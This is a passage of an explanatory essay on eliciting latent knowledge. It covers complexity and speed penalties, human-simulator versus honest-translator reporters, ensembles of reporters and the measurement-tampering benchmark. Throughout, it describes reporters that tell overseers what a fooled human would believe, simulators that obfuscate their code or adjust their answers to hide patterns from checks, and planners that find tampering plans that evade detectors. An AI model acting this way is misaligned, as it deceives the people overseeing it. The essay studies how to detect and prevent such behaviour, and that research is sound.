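| 2% of *N*, without a ceiling | 3 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² | Never |

The translator takes 10⁸, 10¹⁰ and 10¹² bits at the three sizes. In the second row, the simulator grows without limit, but the crossover hardly moves. The reply's proposed ceiling on what people can learn delays the crossover by a factor of 100 but doesn't remove it.

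The reader is right that, with assisted labels, the simulator's length depends on the predictor, at least through the budget. A weaker form of the argument still holds: for some plausible predictor, the translator grows longer than the simulator. This seems likely if gradient descent learns more efficiently than people can, but nobody has estimated how fast either one grows.

Longer simulators also help only if the training questions require the new knowledge. If assisted and unassisted people disagree on a fraction *f* of the questions, training can still pick the old simulator, which has a question loss of *f* but is shorter. If the translator takes 10⁹ bits and the old simulator 10⁸, the translator has the lower total loss only when λ is below *f*/(9 × 10⁸), or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ if *f* is 1%. Label errors require a larger λ, so the developers would need many questions that only well-informed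 people can answer.

In the extreme case, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. Imitative generalization, a speculative proposal, searches through possible changes to the human's net and keeps the one that lets people, with AI help, make the best forecasts. A simulator of these people might have to be about as complex as the predictor, and the premise that the simulator has a fixed length would then fail completely. But the best net for forecasting may not have a node for diamonds. People who used it could forecast the footage and still not know whether the vault was empty, so they couldn't label the answers. They would have to work out which parts of the new net correspond to diamonds and robbers, which is the direct translator's job. Christiano and colleagues think people with enough time to study the net might find the right correspondence obvious once they saw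 it, but have no general procedure for recognizing it.

### Checks across many situations

Developers could also make simulation harder by looking for patterns in the reporter's answers to many different inputs, which doesn't require teaching anyone anything. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the vault stops a robber from taking the diamond 1% of the time. A harmless-looking feature of a plan, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, makes successful camera tampering 49% likely. The predictor has learned this, but people think the chance of tampering is 1%.

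For plans with this feature, the diamond looks safe about half the time. People can explain a safe-looking diamond only by a successful defence or by tampering, and they consider the two equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports each in about a quarter of all cases, and almost never reports both. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and neither event makes the other less likely. Penalizing answers in which one event seems to rule out the other would favour the translator.

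The counterexample is a simulator that adjusts its answers to hide the pattern. To adjust them in the right direction, it has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond looks safe. It could do this by running the predictor on many inputs, which would take more computation as the predictor grew. But running a model only twice the size of the human's might be enough to find the same errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's model, running the smaller model many times would still take far less computation than translating.

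Christiano and colleagues consider this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give honest translation a large computational advantage. Such checks are the most promising way to weaken the premise that the simulator's complexity is fixed, but mainly when developers penalize running time. A running-time penalty matters here because the search for patterns to hide, like the search for vulnerabilities, may take few bits to describe even if it runs for a long time.

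### A predictor that already contains people

The simulators so far have had to contain their own model of people, but a reporter that can use the predictor's weights needs little more than a pointer to the predictor's model of people. This is why Christiano gave the mimicry head only 1,000 bits and the honest head 10,000. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, the 2021 post that introduced the two-head scheme, also considers a 2,000-bit simulator of a careful labelling process that uses AI assistants.

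Christiano expects the careful process to take longer to imitate because a model can't easily simulate another model as large as itself. It might need a trick, such as working out the equilibrium of a game between several models. Even so, he doubts that this takes a huge number of bits. With these numbers, better labellers double the simulator's length, but it is still a fifth of the translator's, so the plain penalty selects the simulator with or without them.

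In the two-head scheme, however, the extra thousand bits decide the outcome. The careful labels rule out the ordinary simulator. The honest head and the ordinary mimicry head together still add a net 1,000 bits, while a model that imitates the careful process adds 2,000. Christiano calls the assumptions behind this comparison "somewhat-heroic". He worries most that the ordinary simulator may need similar tricks to run fast enough, which would shrink the difference.

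Reuse also makes the crossover happen at a much smaller predictor size. If the translator takes 1% of the predictor's length, a 1,000-bit simulator becomes the shorter reporter at *N* = 10⁵. A predictor that contains a 10⁸-bit model of people is at least a thousand times larger than that, so in this example the honest reporter is never simpler once the simulator can reuse that model. Weight sharing therefore strengthens the crossover argument against the penalty.

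Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, describes a related worry about an AI that learns what a strawberry is from labelled examples. One person puts objects on a pedestal, and another, User2, presses a button when she sees a strawberry. The label depends on User2's judgment and the button press as well as on the strawberry, so a concept based on those later steps can predict the labels better than one based on the strawberry itself. If User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, no fact about strawberries can explain the label. For a sufficiently capable AI, the concept that best predicts the labels is therefore whatever causes the button to be pressed.

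This argument is about accuracy, so a complexity penalty could outweigh it if the concept of a strawberry were much simpler than a model of User2. But if the AI already models User2, the wrong concept may be both more accurate and simpler. Yudkowsky also doubts that developers could simply forbid the AI to use its model of User2. The AI might define a strawberry by properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a model of how User2 reacts to it.

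He doesn't think the problem is impossible. One solution he suggests is to let the AI learn the concept well enough and then forbid it to become any more complex. This would keep out a hidden model of User2 if the honest concept is shorter than that model, but not if it is longer. Christiano and colleagues see his problem as essentially the same as theirs. He focuses on errors in the labels and on the overseer's place in the AI's model of the world, while they focus on how simple the human's model is.

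An obvious response is to keep the AI from learning about people. According to a summary in the comments under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a follow-up post concluded that this would solve the problems Christiano described in the original post but seemed hard to do in practice. In the SmartVault, for example, the robbers are people, so a predictor that knew nothing about people would be bad at forecasting robberies.

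Christiano and colleagues argue that even if developers could hide the predictor's model of people, the reporter could build its own. In the example above, this would raise the simulator's length from 1,000 bits to 10⁸, which is still shorter than a long translation. To stop such a simulator, developers would need something other than simplicity to favour honesty. In most other respects, it behaves like a simulator that borrows the predictor's model, so Christiano and colleagues expect it to be the harder problem. They set weight sharing aside for this reason, and because the self-sufficient simulator needs fewer assumptions and applies in any domain, even if the predictor doesn't model people.

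This is a good reason to set weight sharing aside when searching for a worst-case solution, but developers with a particular predictor should still care about it. In the example, preventing reuse moves the crossover from 10⁵ back to 10¹⁰, which could determine whether the penalty favours honesty in their system.

Developers might also look inside the reporter for a model of people, for example by training another network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. ARC received several such proposals, and its counterexample is again a simulator with scrambled code, whose activations would not help the other network.

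## Whether a penalty that fails in the worst case is still useful

Christiano and colleagues describe a possible counterexample to each penalty they consider, but they would still use the penalties if they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare. The disagreement over whether such penalties are useful is about how much a method has to guarantee before developers can rely on it.

### Two standards

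Christiano and colleagues have met two groups of optimists. One group expects honest reporting to be easy, even for extremely capable systems. The other expects that developers will need to train only weaker systems, on tasks that people can break into parts they understand, and that those systems will then help solve the problem for stronger ones. Christiano and colleagues don't rule out either possibility, but they want a method that would still work if both groups were wrong, progress were fast and nobody coordinated. They also argue that today's models may be too weak to show the failures that matter, so experiments could become informative only shortly before developers need the answer.

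In practice, a method's failure on some predictors does no harm if nobody builds them. Christiano and colleagues partly concede this with their caricature of a method that breaks at 10⁹ parameters in a Bayes net but at 10¹² in a messy network. That factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so the method would last about ten more years if developers doubled the size of their predictors every year, and a little over three if they doubled it every four months. The caricature isn't an estimate, and nobody knows the real factor or whether there is one.

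Mallen and colleagues argue for a much weaker standard, under which a reporter can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's outputs or human judges, as long as its errors are decorrelated with theirs. Suppose human inspectors miss 1% of thefts and a translator misses 20%, independently of the inspectors. Together they miss only 0.2%. Adding a perfect human simulator instead would leave the figure at 1%, because it makes the same mistakes as the inspectors.

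### Training many reporters

Christiano and colleagues recommend training a varied set of reporters and treating an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later is most likely doing something like simulating a human, and a human who has been fooled says that all is well. When reporters disagree, the developers should therefore believe the alarming answer, even if only one reporter gives it. They should not take a majority vote, because human simulators could outnumber a reporter that translates the model's knowledge directly.

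Suppose each reporter misses 30% of tampering cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe plans. If their errors are independent, all *k* reporters miss a given case of tampering with probability 0.3*ᵏ*, and at least one raises a false alarm on a given safe plan with probability 1 − 0.99*ᵏ*. The last column of the table gives the probability that all *k* miss when they share a failure that makes them miss together in 10% of tampering cases. In the other 90% they miss independently, at a rate that keeps each reporter's overall miss rate at 30%.

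| Reporters | False alarms | Missed, independent errors | Missed, one shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.24% | 10.05% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

If the reporters share a failure, nearly all the benefit comes from the first few, and adding more brings little except false alarms. The planner makes this worse because its search needs only one tampering plan that gets past every reporter. If the search finds 10,000 tampering plans with excellent footage, ten independent reporters let through an average of 0.06 plans, while ten reporters with the shared failure let through 1,000.

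Having varied reporters therefore matters more than having many. Christiano and colleagues suggest varying the penalties, the definition of complexity, the architecture and the optimization algorithm. They also suggest varying the labels, with some reporters trained on very cautious data and others on the hardest questions that people can still answer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives some support for this from a different task, detecting models that carry a trojan, a planted behaviour that a particular input triggers. It found that combining detectors improved detection, especially when the detectors came from different teams. It measured the distance between two detectors as 1 minus the rank correlation of their outputs. Developers could compute the same number for two reporters, but only on cases they can collect, and two reporters that differ on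 those cases may still fail in the same way on perfect screens.

Training more reporters helps only up to a point, because each one adds false alarms. In the earlier example, about one random subset of the predictor's activations in 20 allowed translation but not simulation. With 59 reporters, each reading a random subset, the chance of including at least one translator is 95%, but at a 1% false-alarm rate each, they would reject 45% of safe plans. When the translator needed many more activations, only one subset in 13,000 worked. The developers would then need about 39,000 reporters, and even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each, practically every plan would trigger at least one alarm.

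Christiano and colleagues warn that the rule fails if training rewards any reporter for saying alarming things, or for being different for its own sake. Without an ensemble, they would probably recommend a much more conservative approach.

### Combining the penalties

Among the combinations they think worth trying is one that adds specificity, complexity and speed. Write *K* for a reporter's length in bits, *S* for the bits it saves in describing the predictor, and *G* for the gates it uses per answer. The combined penalty is

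λ(*K* − *S* + μ*G*)

The saved bits must still have a weight of exactly 1, but developers can choose μ, the number of bits that one gate counts for.

No single value of μ selects the translator for both the tangled predictor and the predictor with 10¹² points in space. In the tangled predictor, the translator took 10¹¹ bits and 2.5 × 10¹⁰ gates, against 10⁸ bits and 8 × 10¹⁰ gates for the simulator. If the translator saves 95% of its own length, it has a lower penalty than the simulator when μ is above about 0.09. In the predictor with 10¹² points, the translator took 10⁷ bits and 10¹³ gates. Ignoring any savings, it has the lower penalty there only when μ is below about 0.000009. Developers who don't know what kind of predictor they have should therefore train reporters at several values of μ.

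As with a penalty on running time alone, speed helps only if the training questions are hard to answer by inference. Christiano and colleagues have no general method for writing such questions and would rely on highly skilled labellers.

Another suggested variant counts the predictor's computation toward the reporter's penalty. The reporter receives only the earlier footage, the actions and the random numbers that the predictor used to draw its outcome, and has to recompute anything else it uses. A reporter that stops when the diamond leaves the room is therefore penalized less than one that recomputes the whole forecast to get the finished footage. In theory, a robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal still defeats this variant, which is one reason to include it in an ensemble instead of relying on it alone.

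### Telling a simulator from a translator

Developers who have trained a reporter would like to know whether it reports what the model knows or simulates what a person would say. Inspecting its code is unreliable because obfuscation can hide a simulator's model of people, but its answers are harder to disguise.

ARC describes a pair of worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which someone has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds if nothing else it can interpret differs between them. Different answers are only weak evidence of translation, because a reporter could also choose at random among the worlds that a person would find plausible. But if the developers know the truth in each world, they can check whether both answers are correct. A reporter that answered each question independently at random would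 get both worlds of a pair right at most a quarter of the time, and all of ten pairs less than once in a million.

The other comparison uses a series of robberies in which a robber raises a screen in front of the camera faster each time. The first screen takes one second, the next half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth goes up between two frames. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth. The simulator reports the theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe. One contest entry proposed penalizing such jumps during training by comparing worlds in which the predictor's activations are close together. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting the word "not" can reverse the facts while barely changing the activations. Using the series to test a finished reporter avoids this problem,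 because the developers can vary the speed of the screen and don't need to measure distances inside the predictor.

Abram Demski's prize-winning entry used the reporter to alter the predictor. The developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the computation that depends on that state, and ask the reporter other questions. If the reporter reads the diamond's position from the predictor's state, an edit that moves the diamond should change the predicted later footage and the answers about it in sensible ways. ARC says this makes most sense when the predictor literally does inference in a Bayes net.

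The first two tests require someone to know a truth that the people who labelled the training data could not see. The developers can arrange that only by giving the labellers less knowledge than others have. A reporter that passes is not simulating the labellers, but it might still be simulating someone better informed.

### Choosing λ when nobody can label the hard cases

Engineers usually choose the weight on a penalty by setting aside some labelled examples and keeping the weight that predicts them best. Here this favours the wrong reporter, the simulator, because the examples set aside contain the same human mistakes. In the earlier example with 0.1% wrong labels, the simulator scores 100% on these examples and the translator scores 99.9%, so engineers would keep the λ of 10⁻¹² that selected the simulator over the λ of 10⁻⁹ that selected the translator.

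Developers could adapt the rule that Mallen and colleagues used to choose a layer, because it needs only labels from the training context. Developers would choose the heaviest penalty that keeps at least 95% of the best reporter's advantage over chance. In the example, that means an accuracy of at least 97.5%, which the translator reaches and the constant answer doesn't. They would give up a little accuracy to avoid a reporter that fits the labels too well.

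The rule can also select shortcuts. Suppose recognizable tampering makes up 1% of the training questions. The earlier shortcut, which checks only whether the picture shows a diamond, is right on the other 99%, so it meets the threshold, and the heaviest acceptable penalty selects it. Developers should apply the threshold separately to the cases of recognizable tampering, because the shortcut gets all of them wrong.

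Beyond the crossover the rule gives no protection, because the simulator is then both the shorter reporter and the more accurate one on the labels. To notice this, developers need some hard cases with known answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest training on weaker data and checking the results against overseers held out of training. Mallen and colleagues point to the same design in 2022 work by Samuel Bowman and others, who called it sandwiching because the model is more capable than the labellers but less capable than the experts who judge the result.

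Suppose novices mislabel 1% of the questions and experts 0.1%, and that the translator is 10⁷ bits long and the simulator 10⁸. Then λ has to be above 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to overcome the novices' mistakes, but only above 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ to overcome the experts'. A λ that recovers the experts' answers from the novices' labels should therefore also be large enough when the experts do the labelling, unless a simulator of an expert is much shorter than a simulator of a novice. If no λ recovers the experts' answers, the developers have learned that the penalty doesn't work on this predictor.

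With an ensemble, the developers wouldn't have to choose the penalty weight as precisely. If they trained seven reporters, one at each power of ten from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, the translator would beat both the simulator and the constant answer at three of those weights. They would discard any reporter that fails on the easy questions and treat an alarm from any of the others as a reason to reject the plan.

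### The measurement-tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) was an early test of reporters on hidden truths. It introduced four datasets in which several measurements stand in for a fact that the training data never reveals. In one, a short Python program puts a diamond in a vault, and then a protector and a robber each run some code. The program prints the highest shine and hardness of anything in the vault, along with a description of its contents. A robber can replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code overwrites the functions that print the shine and the description.

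| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden truth | Training examples | AUROC for predicting a measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, description | Whether the diamond is still there | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find in three checks | Whether an AI in the story met its profit target | 3,825 | 0.92 |
| Text properties | Three traits of a rewritten text | Whether the original met the condition for adding them | 5,313 | 0.84 |
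| Function correctness | Results of test cases | Whether the program is correct | 113,560 | 0.77 |

Roger and colleagues trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters as predictors of the measurements. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. A reporter's score is its AUROC at distinguishing cases where all the measurements are correctly positive from cases where tampering made them all positive. A reporter that only forecasts the measurements should score little better than 0.5, unless its confidence differs between the two kinds of case.

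The reporter closest to the complexity proposal was a linear probe on the frozen predictor, trained only on trusted cases. On the stories it scored significantly below 0.5, so it tended to rate tampered cases as more trustworthy than honest ones. The probe was very simple and fit its clean labels, but it had learned a feature that ranked cases the wrong way round on the harder stories.

The best method on the stories and the text properties used disagreement between measurements, which occurs when someone tampers with three measurements but succeeds with only two. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate these cases from cases without tampering, then used it to look for tampering that had succeeded completely. It beat the simple baselines on both datasets but did much worse than a probe trained on the hidden truth. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines, but the models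 also predicted the test results poorly, so the predictor may not have learned to tell which programs were correct.

On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one passage that these four came close to the probe trained on true labels, but in another that none did.

They tuned their training settings only on how well the models predicted measurements, as the vault's owners would have to, but they used the true labels to decide which techniques to present. This probably makes the results look a little better than they should. They also wrote the tampering by hand or had GPT-4 generate it. They never trained a system to evade the detectors, but a planner that searches for plans its reporters approve would evade them.

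These 2023 results don't test a penalty directly. Roger and colleagues didn't compare reporters trained with different weights on complexity, and Mallen and colleagues fixed the L2 penalty on their logistic-regression probes at 0.001. More recent experiments with hidden truths, such as Li and colleagues' 2025 tests with invented people and Karvonen and colleagues' tests with secret words, studied reporters as large as the predictor, with no penalty to keep them small.

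### What a pass would imply for larger predictors

Suppose developers ran the missing experiment. On a series of predictors, each twice the size of the last, they would train reporters at many values of λ on labels with a known error rate, and record the range of λ that recovers the hidden truth. With the earlier numbers (0.1% wrong labels, a 10⁸-bit simulator and a translator that takes 1% of the predictor's length), the results would be:

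| Predictor (bits) | Translator (bits) | Largest workable λ divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 4,500 |
| 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁷ | 2,000 |
| 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁷ | 750 |
| 8 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁷ | 125 |
| 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁸ | None |

A single successful test at 4 × 10⁹ bits would look reassuring, with a range of 750 to aim for, but the method fails two doublings later. In this example, the ratio of the simulator's length to the translator's is 1 plus the range divided by 499. If the developers tested at every doubling, they could work out that the translator had reached 10%, 20%, 40% and then 80% of the simulator's length, and expect the next doubling to fail. If they tested only at tenfold steps, they would go from a range of 4,500 directly to the crossover.

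The forecast assumes that the translator keeps growing in the same way. Christiano and colleagues worry that for some predictors it wouldn't, because a larger model might start to reason in terms that its predecessors never used. They are also pessimistic about predictors that contain learned optimizers, meaning predictors that run a learning or planning process of their own while making a prediction. The knowledge they want to elicit may then sit inside that process, where a reporter trained on the outer model could miss it. For large enough models of this kind, they expect that their whole practical recipe, including the ensemble, "would almost certainly break down", and this could not be foreseen from a smooth trend across smaller predictors without an inner process.
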